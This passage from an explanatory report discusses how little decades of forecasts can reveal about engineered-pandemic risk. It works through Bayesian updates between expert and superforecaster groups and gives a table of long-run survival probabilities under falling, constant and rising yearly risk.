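Years without an engineered pandemic will do little to show which of the tournament's groups was right. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the experts and the superforecasters were equally likely to be right about engineered pathogens. If no engineered pandemic happens by 2050, that person should raise their confidence in the superforecasters only from 50 to 52 per cent. If one does happen, they should raise their confidence in the experts from 50 to 84 per cent.

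A claim that every ban eventually fails concerns much longer periods, over which small differences in the trend decide the outcome, as the survival formula showed. The table follows three possible paths from a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent in 2050, which is close to both groups' average for the second half of the century.

| Yearly risk after 2050 | Chance of a pandemic, 2050–2100 | Chance of none by 3050 | Chance of none ever |
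|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 per cent a year | 2.0% | 95% | 95% |
| Stays constant | 2.5% | 61% | 0 |
| Rises by 1 per cent a year | 3.2% | almost 0 | 0 |

The three paths end very differently, but the forecasts for 2100 under each differ by only about one percentage point, far less than the disagreement between the tournament's groups. Even accurate forecasts for this century could not distinguish the paths unless they were precise to a fraction of a percentage point.

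Clancy's model also assumes that each year brings some chance that past trends stop being a useful guide, for instance because of a nuclear war or transformative AI. If that chance were 2 per cent a year, past trends would have a 36 per cent chance of still being useful after 50 years, and less than a 2 per cent chance after 200.
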